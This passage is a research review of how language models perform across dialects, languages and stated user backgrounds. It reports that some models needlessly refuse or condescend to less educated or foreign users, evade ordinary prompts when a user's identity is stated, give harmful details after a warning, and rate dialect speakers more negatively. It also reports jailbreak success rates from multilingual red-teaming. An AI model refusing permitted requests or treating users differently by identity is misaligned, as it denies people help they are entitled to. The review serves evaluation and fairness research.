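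Pan and colleagues prefer the conditional figure because it picks out questions that a model can answer in one dialect but not in another. That is reasonable to measure, but it needs a comparison with questions reworded within standard English, because that rewording would also make the model miss some questions it had answered correctly.

The overall scores are also hard to compare, because each dialect covers only the questions that its rules could change. GPT-4o mini scored worst in Chicano English, at 6.1 points below standard English, but the Chicano rules changed only 6,772 of 11,672 questions, and those may have been harder. On questions the model had answered correctly in standard English, Chicano English had the smallest loss of the six dialects.

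A few dialect rules caused much of the loss, including using "it" where standard English has "there", leaving out forms of "be", and using "y'all". On questions where one of these rules applied, that rule alone accounted for at least 45% of the loss, and for 64–85% in African American, Appalachian and Southern English. Developers could therefore probably reduce the gap by training models on a few constructions.

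### An email assistant that misses requests

More recent models still have trouble with dialect text of this kind. In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra as an email assistant. The model answered 400 questions about an email archive, handled 50 conversations that required software tools (ToolTalk), and did 90 email tasks in a simulated office (WorkBench). The researchers rewrote the requests in four varieties of English using grammatical rules, and in different styles using a language model. The table shows the change in each score, in percentage points.

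| Version of the request | Email questions (92.8% originally) | ToolTalk (52.7% originally) | WorkBench (90.7% originally) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian English | −3.9 | −14.7 | −1.9 |
| Singaporean English | −2.6 | −8.7 | −7.0 |
| Black South African English | −2.7 | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| Nigerian English | −2.7 | −6.8 | −0.4 |
| Ungrammatical | −1.8 | −9.3 | −4.1 |
| Concise | 0.0 | −9.0 | +4.1 |
| Formal | −1.0 | −13.9 | −12.2 |
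| Indirect | −3.2 | −22.4 | −10.7 |

All four varieties significantly reduced accuracy on the email questions. The system found the right email almost as often as before, so most of the loss came later, when the model interpreted the request and answered it.

The ToolTalk results are harder to attribute to dialect. Shortening a request lowered the score by 9 points, though Chen and colleagues had meant the concise version as a neutral control. Only Indian English clearly lowered it more. On both tool-using tasks, formal or indirect requests in standard English also lowered scores more than most of the dialects did. Part of the apparent dialect gap may therefore be a general weakness with unfamiliar wording, and distinguishing the two requires testing rewordings in standard English.

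### Whether generated dialect resembles real dialect

Rules make it easy to rewrite thousands of questions in a dialect, but people don't use every feature of their dialect in every sentence. Chen and colleagues set the density of dialect features to the maximum and describe the results as synthetic stress tests, not as samples of how anyone writes. Multi-VALUE's default settings, which Pan and colleagues used, also make rare features more common than they are in actual use.

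The rules themselves may be wrong. Most come from eWAVE, linguists' database of grammatical features in varieties of English. Multi-VALUE's creators had speakers of several dialects check its output. But in *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026), native linguists rated how common each feature is among users of their dialect today, and their ratings matched the database only 34% of the time. The linguists also found many of the generated sentences exaggerated or old-fashioned; one system had put "thou" into modern Irish English.

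eWAVE also covers only grammar. It leaves out spelling and vocabulary, such as the Irish "hot press" for a linen closet. Generated text can therefore be too hard for a model because it has too many grammatical features, or too easy because it lacks the words and idioms that real speakers use. The direction of the error isn't obvious in advance, so researchers have to compare generated text with text written by speakers.

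### Questions rewritten by speakers

Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*. They built a benchmark called ReDial by hiring 13 speakers of African American English to rewrite 1,216 problems in programming, mathematics, logic and planning. Other speakers checked that the rewrites sounded natural, and people who did not speak the dialect checked that no essential information was missing. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by some of the models tested in late 2024.

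| Model | All problems: standard | All problems: African American English | Planning: standard | Planning: African American English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 89.2 | 86.6 | 94.2 | 92.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 81.0 | 87.9 | 71.7 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 71.6 | 78.3 | 31.2 |
| GPT-4o, told to reason step by step | 82.6 | 78.4 | 76.2 | 66.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.3 | 59.9 | 39.2 | 11.2 |

Average accuracy across all the models fell from 59.7% to 52.9%. Only Llama 3 8B had no significant loss. The planning problems, which asked how long a set of overlapping steps would take, made up a fifth of the benchmark but caused about four fifths of GPT-4o's loss. Telling GPT-4o to reason step by step removed most of its planning gap, and o1, which was trained to reason before answering, had only a small planning gap. Current models generally reason this way, so their gaps may well be smaller than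 the 2024 average. But with step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4's gap grew from 6.7 to 11.5 points.

Lin and colleagues also applied dialect rules to the standard versions of the same problems. The more features they added, the worse the models did, but even the most heavily altered text lowered performance less than the speakers' rewrites did. At least in this case, generated dialect understated the gap. One reason is that the speakers changed whole phrases, not only grammar. For example, a speaker might write "wrap it up" where the standard version of a programming problem asked for an answer to be encoded.

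Some of these changes may also have made the problems less precise. GPT-4o treated "you gon' write a python function" in one rewrite as a general statement and missed the instruction about what to name the function. A programmer who spoke the dialect would probably have understood it, but some of the looser wordings of quantities in the mathematics problems might confuse people too. The best test would be to have speakers of the dialect solve both versions.

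Dialect text written by speakers doesn't always produce a large gap. For *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (Tran, Chau and colleagues, 2026), people from six regions rewrote 400 items in their own dialects, producing 2,400 rewrites. The tasks were recognising emotions, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and two kinds of reading comprehension. Scores fell by an average of 2.8 points across ten models.

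That average includes a 0.4-point gain in the Northern dialect, which is close to standard written Vietnamese, and losses of 4.7 and 6.2 points in two dialects of the north-central coast. GPT-4o, the largest model, lost about one point on average across the six dialects and two in its worst, while Mistral 7B lost 9.5 points in its worst. A requirement to test models in Vietnamese would miss most of this variation if it covered only the standard language.

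Flawed rewrites may account for part of the Vietnamese gaps. Reviewers judged that 72.1% of the rewrites fully preserved the meaning, 21.4% partly preserved it and 6.5% did not. The average loss is under three points, so even a few bad rewrites could noticeably affect it. They could explain the difference between regions only if they were concentrated in the two worst-affected dialects. Tran and colleagues also chose items with many words that vary by region, so the average loss in everyday use is probably smaller.

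### Checking a translation by translating it back

Researchers can also start from text that people wrote in dialect and translate it into the standard language. The dialect is then real, but the translation may have changed the meaning. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) controls for this with back-translation. The researchers had Gemini 3 Flash translate 17,479 tweets from African American English into standard English and then back.

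Six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters labelled every version as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers kept only cases where native speakers judged the back-translation natural and the model gave it the same label as the original, since the meaning had then probably survived both translations. If the model labelled the standard version differently in these cases, the difference is more likely to come from the dialect.

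Before this control, the label changed between the original and the standard version for 15% to 53% of tweets, depending on the model. With the control, the range was 13% to 48%, so translation errors seem to explain little of these changes.

But the highest figures, those for Llama 3.1 70B and a DeepSeek model, are misleading. The published rates imply that Llama gave the original and the back-translation, both in African American English, the same label only about 53% of the time. It gave the original and the standard version the same label almost as often, 47% of the time. Bad back-translations can't be the reason, because the other four models gave the original and the back-translation the same label in roughly 92–98% of cases. Evidently, Llama and the DeepSeek model often change their labels when the wording changes, even when the dialect stays the same.

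The other four models provide better evidence of a dialect effect. Their labels matched 12 to 18 points less often when the dialect changed than when only the wording did. This gap could overstate the effect if the standard versions sounded calmer than the originals and the back-translations restored the emotion along with the slang. The experiment doesn't establish which label is correct, but two versions with the same meaning should get the same label. A company that used such a model to sort customer complaints would treat some customers differently because of how they write.

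### Accuracy when the user states a background

Users can also say who they are. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, placed a short biography before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions. The biographies varied the user's education, command of English and country. The questions came from SciQ, a set of science exam questions, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

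Some of the biographies differed in several ways at once. "Alexei", for example, comes from a Russian village, had little schooling and writes in broken English. In a more controlled experiment, the researchers changed only the stated education and country, kept the language and hobbies nearly identical, and measured accuracy on SciQ.

| Stated background | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
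| None | 96.2 | 88.7 | 95.6 |
| United States, high education | 95.4 | 67.4 | 94.1 |
| Iran, high education | 96.0 | 77.0 | 94.8 |
| United States, low education | 96.2 | 74.3 | 91.7 |
| Iran, low education | 95.4 | 66.0 | 69.3 |

Only Claude clearly shows the pattern in the paper's title. Its score fell 4 points for the less educated American and 26 for the less educated Iranian, but barely changed for the educated Iranian. GPT-4's score barely changed in this experiment, though with some of the other biographies it did slightly worse for less educated users. Llama lost at least 11 points with every biography, including the educated American's, so the extra text itself seems to have lowered its score.

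The closest follow-up on newer models is *Who's Asking?* by Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025). They gave six models factual questions from five tests, with or without a description of the user. Some descriptions were irrelevant to the question, as when an aspiring shipbroker asked where a biologist had studied medicine. Instructing the models to be objective generally reduced the effect of the descriptions. The table shows accuracy in percent for two generations of one model.

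| Test | Claude 3 Sonnet: no description | Unrelated description | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: no description | Unrelated description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 87.6 | 60.0 | 92.8 | 92.3 |
| PubMedQA (biomedical research) | 40.2 | 18.1 | 53.2 | 44.1 |
| SimpleQA (short, obscure facts) | 12.2 | 5.1 | 31.5 | 31.4 |

The newer model was much more stable. Llama 4 and DeepSeek-R1 also lost little accuracy, except that both did worse on PubMedQA and Llama 4 did worse on SimpleQA. The experiment didn't repeat the comparison of countries, but it included users with a very basic reading level, perhaps the closest match to the less educated users in the 2024 study. Compared with giving no description, describing users this way significantly lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on only one of the five tests.

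Some user descriptions still had large effects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on SimpleQA fell from 31.5% to 16.0% for a user described as sceptical and to 14.5% for one described as credulous. A newer model that no longer performs worse for users with one trait may therefore still perform worse for users with another.

### Needless refusals

Poole-Dayan and colleagues counted refusals as failures to answer correctly, so refusals contributed to Claude's lower accuracy. Claude 3 Opus refused 10.9% of the questions from less educated foreign users, 3.0% from less educated Americans and 3.6% without a biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused at most 2% for any group. In one case, Claude declined to tell a Russian villager when ovulation usually occurs and suggested talking about fishing or old cars instead, though it answered the same question for everyone else.

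The researchers read the refusals and found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's responses to less educated users, compared with less than 1% for highly educated ones. Some of this may be because Claude misread the biography as a character to play, since it wrote several responses in broken English. Akpinar and colleagues found the same confusion in a few cases, including one where a model declined a geography question because it was answering as an orthodontist. But role-play doesn't explain why Claude told some users that a topic was outside their life experience.

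Many of the wrong answers in Akpinar and colleagues' experiment were refusals too. They examined 2,000 cases in which an unrelated description of the user had changed whether the answer was correct. In 868 of them, the model responded that it lacked the information, although it could answer the question without the description. In 206 it refused because the question seemed irrelevant to the user, and in 65 it refused on ethical grounds. For example, when a user described as a skilled safecracker asked which country's parliament is called the Vouli, the model declined to help with illegal activities. Training such a model on more facts wouldn't prevent these refusals, because it can already produce the correct answers.

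A user's stated race can also affect whether a model refuses. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) gave two open models the openings of 2,219 Wikipedia sentences on gender, race, religion and politics, and asked for a one-sentence response. Qwen 3 never refused, but Gemma 3 was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who said he was Black than one who said he was White.

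Only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 failures to respond properly were explicit refusals on policy grounds, so few of them look like safety decisions. The rest were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt when the user had already given it. These evasions occurred for about 28% of the prompts from the Black user and an average of 19% from the White and Singaporean users, but only 4% when the user gave no biography. Most of the increase therefore came from including a biography, and a smaller part from the user's race. Haq and Saldías attribute the pattern to safety filters that react to identity words, but Gemma may also have been confused when a user described as a sales executive asked for help with half a sentence.

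Writing the instruction in dialect, without stating an identity, did not produce this rise in refusals. The instruction in African American English led to about as few evasions as the plain instruction. That comparison is a fairer test of Haq and Saldías's claim that dialect weakens the model's safeguards. The prompts were also harmless, so the experiment can't show how dialect affects the refusal of harmful requests.

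*No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that the choice of model affected needless refusals most, followed by the task, the stated identity and the wording of the prompt. Newer model families mostly refused less than their predecessors, but newer versions of Gemma refused more, so developers have to repeat the test for each release.

### Different judgements of the person

A model can answer a speaker's questions correctly and still associate the speaker with more negative traits. Hofmann and colleagues measured this in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024) by adapting a 1960s technique in which listeners rate speakers' personalities from recordings in different languages or dialects. In their version, a model reads a tweet in African American English or its equivalent in standard English, and the researchers measure the probability the model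 assigns to various adjectives as descriptions of the author.

*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) reports that most of the models Hofmann and colleagues tested associated African American English with more negative traits than any human stereotypes about African Americans recorded since the 1930s. When the prompt named the author's race, the associations were more favourable. Larger models were no better, and training on human feedback widened the gap between stated and hidden attitudes. A developer who tested a model only by asking it about Black people would therefore have seen little wrong with it.

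Abdullah and Orji repeated the method with ten open models and 260 sentences, each in standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. The prompts asked about the writer as a tenant, a neighbour or a roommate. For each adjective, such as "reliable" or "messy", they calculated

q = score(adjective | dialect) − score(adjective | standard American English)

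where the score is the average log-probability of the adjective's tokens after the prompt. A positive q for "messy" means that the model associates the word more strongly with the dialect than with standard American English.

All ten models associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives, and Pidgin fared worst. Nigerian Standard English did better than standard American English for tenants but worse as the relationship became more personal. The two Nigerian varieties got very different results, which dislike of Nigerian speakers alone can't explain, so the prestige of a variety seems to matter as well. This comparison is weaker than the one for African American English because a language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, although two native speakers checked them.

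Other recent work confirms the bias against African American English but casts doubt on the idea that models stop showing it when a prompt names the group. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model to rate each tweet in 2,019 pairs for 12 traits on a scale from 1 to 5. The models rated the African American English versions as less intelligent, less polite, less articulate and more aggressive. Naming the dialect made the differences larger, the opposite of what Hofmann and colleagues had found for race. *Aligning to What?* (2025) also found unfavourable associations in every model it tested when the prompt stated that someone was African American.

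Some of the difference in ratings could be due to formality rather than dialect. Crowd workers wrote the standard versions of the tweets, and a carefully worded sentence may seem more articulate than a casual one in any dialect. Informal tweets in standard English would be a useful control. Formality is a less convincing explanation for the ratings of aggression, and it can't explain why naming the dialect changed the ratings when the tweets stayed the same.

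None of these experiments measured decisions about real people. A model that assigns a higher probability to "messy" might still approve the same tenants, and Abdullah and Orji say that they did not study such decisions. But Kondapally and colleagues found that the bias grew when they gave a model both versions side by side, which is closer to how an employer would use a model to rank applicants.

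Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama to give both versions of a tweet the same scores. This reduced the average gap when the model rated tweets one at a time, but not consistently when it compared them side by side. A developer who tested only single ratings could therefore wrongly conclude that the model was ready to rank people.

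## Native-speaker tests, audits of public chatbots and developers' reports

Matched prompts let researchers change one thing at a time, but software translated or rewrote many of the prompts described so far, and the graders often couldn't read the language. Governments have also run tests with native speakers, campaign groups have put topical questions to chatbots, and developers publish refusal rates for their own models. Most of this evidence is closer to everyday use than the matched-prompt studies, but less controlled.

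### A joint government test in ten languages

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on a test that Singapore's AI Safety Institute led with government bodies from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They started with 699 English prompts: 251 jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around a model's safety training), 148 about private or sensitive information, and 100 each about intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. They translated these into Cantonese, Persian, French, Japanese, Korean, Swahili, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, producing more than 6,000 new prompts. Native speakers checked the translations.

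The institutes gave the prompts to two open models from 2024, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Native speakers marked an answer as acceptable if it was relevant and didn't enable harm. One model averaged 85.1% acceptable answers and the other 73.7%, but Vij and colleagues don't say which model got which score. Scores in other languages, including well-resourced ones such as Mandarin and Japanese, were generally lower than in English, but all were within about 10 to 15 points of the English score.

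The gap depended on the kind of harm. Both models were weakest against jailbreaks, especially outside English, and at least one of them gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Swahili. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in other languages. One scored about 8 points lower in English than in its best language, and the other 14 points lower.

A single score for each language therefore depends on how many prompts of each kind the test contains. Jailbreaks made up 36% of the full set, but the Cantonese test had none, because its translators covered only the intellectual property prompts and about a third of the privacy ones. The Cantonese answers were worse than the English ones about as often as they were better. That could mean that the models are safer in Cantonese than in Japanese, or that the test left out the category where a gap was most likely.

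Some of the shortfall in other languages may reflect incoherent answers rather than unsafe ones. Answers had to be relevant to count as acceptable, and the models produced more gibberish in Persian, Telugu and Swahili. When asked in Telugu about a person's parents, one model replied with an incoherent story about a film star and then switched to English.

### Where the judge model and the native speakers disagreed

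A third language model graded the same answers. The Frontier Model Forum cites this exercise as evidence that judge models and human experts can differ. The table shows how often they differed.

| Language | Answers on which the judge model and people disagreed |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Persian | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| Cantonese, English, Malay, Swahili | 5% or less |

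In Japanese and Telugu, the disagreement was about as large as the biggest safety gaps between languages, so a test that relied on the judge model alone could easily have hidden a gap or produced a false one.

Most often, the judge model was too lenient. It tended to accept answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. In one case, a user had a lock of hair from a named person and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model mentioned legal and ethical considerations but explained what the test would need. The judge model accepted the answer because of the warning, while the human annotator rejected it because the details would help the user go ahead.

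The disagreement doesn't follow the amount of text available in each language, since Japanese had the most disagreement and Swahili was among the languages with the least. Different institutes marked different languages, and most languages had few annotators, so some of the variation probably comes from how strict the annotators were. Having the same bilingual annotators mark two languages would help separate their standards from the judge model's mistakes.

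Native speakers also noticed that the models often refused indirectly in French, Korean, Japanese and Persian, where a blunt "no" would seem impolite. In Cantonese, the models sometimes answered a harmful request by describing legal alternatives, without saying that they wouldn't help. A program that searches for refusal phrases would miss such answers, even if its list of phrases were perfectly translated.

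### Stereotypes that local people look for

Participants in the joint test all worked from the same list of harms. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, took a more open approach in late 2024 by organising a red-teaming challenge, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Over 350 people from nine countries tested four models for stereotypes in English and regional languages, according to Singapore AISI's *IMDA’s AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). Campaign Asia reported that the models were Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 70B, Aya 23 8B and SEA-LION, a Singaporean model.

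The challenge began with 54 experts in fields such as language and culture from China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. According to IMDA's *Red Teaming Challenge* (2025), participants discussed possible kinds of bias in workshops, and IMDA then chose those that mattered most in their countries, including gender, religion, ethnicity and national identity. Local people therefore helped choose the strata, which also affected what they found. In GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026), an IMDA representative says that race may matter more in Singapore, and religion or geography elsewhere. A list of stereotypes drawn up in one country would therefore be a poor test for another.

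IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* reports that the experts found over 1,000 prompts that produced harmful stereotypes. That number doesn't show how often the models fail for ordinary users, because the experts were trying to make them fail. It also doesn't show which language is least safe, because participants wrote their own prompts and some were probably better at it than others. Red teaming is much better for finding groups that a test has overlooked. A developer could then write matched prompts for those groups and measure how often the model fails.

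### What locally written tests catch

A translated test keeps the list of harms chosen in the country where the original was written. In South Korea, for example, many tenants pay their landlord a large deposit, called *jeonse*, instead of monthly rent, and criminals have exploited this system to commit fraud. Translating American questions about scams would not uncover these frauds. Translation can also turn a harmful request into a harmless one. The Canadian team in the joint test pointed out that a prompt about infringing the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* made no sense under Canadian law, because the copyright had expired there in 2016.

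*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers ten countries, each in one language, with 5,500 test cases. Half of the harm categories for each country are specific to that country. Language models searched the web for local problems and drafted the prompts, and two native speakers per country chose the best ones. This makes the test more local than a translated one, but the native speakers could only choose from what the models had drafted.

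For each country, 450 of the cases are jailbreaks. An attack counts as successful even if the model gives only partial or indirect guidance, so these success rates can't be compared directly with the unsafe-response rates from other tests. The other 100 cases are ordinary requests that contain a cultural mistake the user hasn't noticed, such as throwing away bread at an event in Türkiye, where many people find this disrespectful. The table shows results, in percent, for seven of the ten large models that Choi and colleagues tested.

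| Model | Successful attacks: US | Successful attacks: UAE | Successful attacks: ten-country average | Cultural mistakes noticed: ten-country average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.4 | 9.1 | 2.8 | 68.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.0 | 21.1 | 5.9 | 72.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 7.1 | 40.4 | 18.1 | 60.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.1 | 26.2 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.4 | 78.4 | 43.4 | 76.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.4 | 63.8 | 47.1 | 64.4 |
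| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.0 | 68.7 | 92.0 | 11.5 |

Claude Opus 4.6 has a low average, but attacks written for the UAE succeeded 21.1% of the time, compared with 7.1% in its next-worst country, South Korea. Averages also hide a conflict between two sets of results for Grok. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of earlier versions, Grok gave more unsafe answers in English than in any other language. On XL-SafetyBench, Grok 4.20 was by far the safest in English, with attacks succeeding 3.1% of the time for the US and between 21% and 48% for the other nine countries. A developer who ran only one of these tests could therefore work on the wrong language. The newer version may behave differently, or Grok may resist disguised attacks in English better than it resists plain requests.

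The prompts in local tests aren't matched across countries, so an attack written for the UAE may be cleverer than one written for the US. Choi and colleagues also can't separate the effect of the Arabic language from that of the country. They kept only attacks that had worked against models used during development, which adds to the problem. However, different models responded very differently to the same prompts. Attacks for the UAE succeeded more often than those for the US against most of the ten models but less often against Llama, so the UAE attacks can't simply be stronger in every case.

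The cultural cases measure something that refusal tests don't. Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed the most mistakes, but 43.4% of the attacks on it succeeded. Across the seven models that developers offer only as a service, the two scores had no statistically significant relationship. The ten models recognised 83.2% of the cultural problems when the request was short and direct, but only 49.9% when the problem was a detail in a longer task, so a quiz on local customs would considerably overstate how useful the models are.

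Choi and colleagues also tested 27 models built for particular countries. They found that several gave few harmful answers only because their answers were irrelevant or incoherent, similar to what Dahir found in Somali. CroissantLLM, a French model, had an attack success rate of just 8.0%, but it scored close to chance on general exam questions.

### Questions about the Iran war in Persian

In March 2026, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok about the war in Iran. Its report, *Lost in Translation*, shares its title with a paper on reward models but is unrelated to it. The ADL put each question to each chatbot ten times in English and ten times in Persian, collecting 800 answers. (The report gives the number of questions as eight, but 800 answers would require ten, and one of its examples comes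 from "Prompt 10".)

The ADL found that every chatbot gave better answers in English. For example, Gemini described the word "Jewlike" as antisemitic in English, but in Persian it usually treated the same question as one about international relations. The Persian word is a familiar insult, so the two versions don't test quite the same thing. A model might reasonably explain a familiar insult less, though it should still avoid endorsing it.

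The missing news is easier to judge. When asked in English whether Americans were dying for Israel in the war, Gemini and Claude reported American casualties. When asked in Persian, they often described what might happen if a war broke out, although it had already begun. Some Persian answers did better, such as Claude's reply to a similar question, which gave the date of the first strikes and the number of Americans killed by then.

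A likely reason is that the chatbots searched the web less often in Persian. The ADL found nearly 300 links in ChatGPT's English answers and none in its Persian ones. If so, changing when the chatbots search might fix the problem, but more safety training in Persian wouldn't.

The evidence for these differences is a set of examples. ADL's *AI Chatbots Consistently Fail to Identify and Reject Antisemitism in Persian* (2026), the press release from July, claims that the failures are consistent, but readers can't check this because the report doesn't give the share of answers that failed in either language. The analysts also read most of the Persian answers in a translation by Gemini, which belongs to one of the families they were testing. A native speaker reviewed only a random sample of 20 answers and some of the quoted ones. Translation could have made some answers sound vaguer, but it couldn't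 have removed the links or turned a current war into a hypothetical one.

### US election questions in English and Spanish

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies disinformation and extremism, tested six models on election questions. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked each model 20 questions about each of ten US states in both languages, for a total of 2,400 answers. Fifteen of the questions were practical, such as whether a voter can vote by mail. The other five contained a false or misleading claim about elections in that state.

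For the practical questions, the researchers wrote full answers from official sources, and seven analysts compared the models' answers with them. An answer counted as correct only if it was also complete enough for a voter to act on. Across all six models, the share of correct answers fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish.

| Model | Correct and complete in English | Drop in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
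| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 7 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | more than 20 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 10 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 14 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | more than 20 points |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | more than 20 points |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini differ by 5 points in English but by at least 18 in Spanish. An election office that compared them only in English would consider them nearly equal.

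The gap here is large even though Spanish is not a low-resource language and Claude models do almost as well on exam questions in Spanish as in English. Most of the drop came from answers that were correct but omitted a deadline, an exception or an accepted form of identification. Multiple-choice questions can't detect these omissions because they don't require the model to decide what else a reader needs to know. The share of wrong or outdated answers also rose, from 12% to 18%.

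The models also left out information in English when a question didn't ask about a rule directly. Utah asks voters to write a four-digit identification number on a postal ballot, but officials can use the signature instead if the number is missing. When the question was about this rule, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature. Of 36 answers to broader questions about postal voting, only nine mentioned the number, and four of those explained the alternative. The models had the information but usually left it out of broader answers, much as they missed cultural mistakes in longer tasks on XL-SafetyBench.

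When questions contained false claims, the models rejected the claim almost as often in Spanish (89% of answers) as in English (91%). The Spanish versions would therefore have passed an election safety test limited to misinformation, although they were much worse at telling people how to vote. About one in six Spanish answers to the questions containing false claims had no link, compared with 3% in English, and 69% directed users to official sources, compared with 81% in English.

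Answers without links were much worse. Only a third of the practical answers with no citation were complete, and fewer than one in ten were in Spanish. De la Fuente and colleagues think the model probably hadn't searched the web in those cases. Together with the missing links in Persian, this suggests that some language gaps come from the software that decides when to search, not only from what the model has learned.

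The overall drop of 16 points is too large to be luck, but the figures for single models are less certain. The researchers asked each question once, so GPT-5.5's drop of 7 points is about 11 answers out of 150. They also chose states with recent legal changes, which makes the test harder than a typical election question. When a pair of answers received very different grades in the two languages, they had analysts check that the difference was real. Answer length doesn't explain the drop, because the Spanish answers were at least as long as the English ones.

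De la Fuente and colleagues argue that the gap is unlikely to close by itself as models improve, because models omit information rather than lack it. Their results are inconclusive on this point. The model that performed best in English had the smallest drop, which suggests that improvement can help, but the second-best had one of the largest.

### The model and the product

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* doesn't quite measure what voters see. De la Fuente and colleagues queried five of the six models through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to a model. They typed questions into a consumer chatbot only for Muse Spark. The ADL, by contrast, used accounts on the public platforms.

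A chat product contains more than a model. The developer usually puts a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before each conversation. It may also add filters that block some requests or answers, a web search tool and a memory of earlier chats. Any of these can work better in one language than another. A filter that rarely detects harmful requests in Hindi could leave the product less safe in Hindi even if the model is equally safe in every language. A good filter could also make up for a weakness in the model.

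Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, on harmful and harmless requests in 16 areas of its usage policy, both through the API without a system prompt and with the system prompt from its chat product, claude.ai. For harmful requests, the harmless-response rate, the share of answers that didn't help with the harm, was 94.67% without the system prompt and 99.53% with it. The table gives the equivalent unsafe-response rates, together with over-refusal, in percent.

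| Model | Unsafe responses: API | Unsafe responses: claude.ai | Over-refusal: API | Over-refusal: claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66 | 1.46 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.54 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.59 |

The system prompt reduced Fable 5.1's unsafe responses by a factor of eleven but caused a few more needless refusals. It also made Fable 5.1 safer than Opus 5 in the chat product, although Fable 5.1 was less safe through the API. In longer conversations testing child safety, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout 84% of conversations without the system prompt and 100% with it.

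A company that builds its own service on the API doesn't get the claude.ai system prompt, so the 99.53% doesn't apply to its customers. The 94.67% doesn't quite apply either, because Anthropic left out the real-time checks and monitoring it uses in production. A regulator who wants to protect users has to test the finished product. But testing only the product would leave every other business that uses the model without a relevant figure, and a small change to the system prompt could make the result outdated.

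IMDA has also moved from testing models for stereotypes to testing apps for data leaks. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes how over 80 participants from 14 Asian countries tested apps in its latest challenge. GovInsider reports that the weaknesses were more pronounced in regional languages than in English.

### What the published averages leave out

Anthropic ran its refusal tests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, but published only the average over all seven, which could hide differences between languages. It also published only a single average for accuracy, covering 42 languages.

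If every language had the same number of requests and all the unsafe responses through the API were in one language, the unsafe rate in that language would be 7 × 5.33%, or about 37%. In the chat product, the rate in any one language could be at most 7 × 0.47%, or about 3.3%. The second limit is quite reassuring, because when an average is close to perfect and covers only a few groups, no group can be doing very badly.

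The limit is much weaker for combinations of language and policy area, since sixteen areas and seven languages make 112 combinations. If each had the same number of requests, the model could give unsafe responses to about half of the requests in one combination, such as self-harm in Hindi, and still reach 99.53% in the chat product. Through the API, it could fail on every request in five combinations and most requests in a sixth.

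Through the API, Fable 5.1's average harmless-response rate is 1.67 points lower than Opus 5's. Anthropic attributes most of that gap to requests about illegal substances, one of 16 policy areas, so that area accounts for more than 0.83 points. If the areas were equally large, Fable 5.1's rate for illegal substances would have to be at least 13 points lower than Opus 5's, a difference that is barely visible in the average.

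The gap is less alarming because in these failures Fable 5.1 often refused the request itself but then gave practical details meant to reduce harm. In one case, it declined to name a dose for an injection but described how to inject more safely. Anthropic counted such answers as failures even when they discouraged drug use. This strict rule catches refusals or warnings followed by useful details, which the judge model in the joint test tended to miss. The two tests would therefore give different rates for identical answers, which is another reason not to compare developers' figures unless they used the same grading rule.

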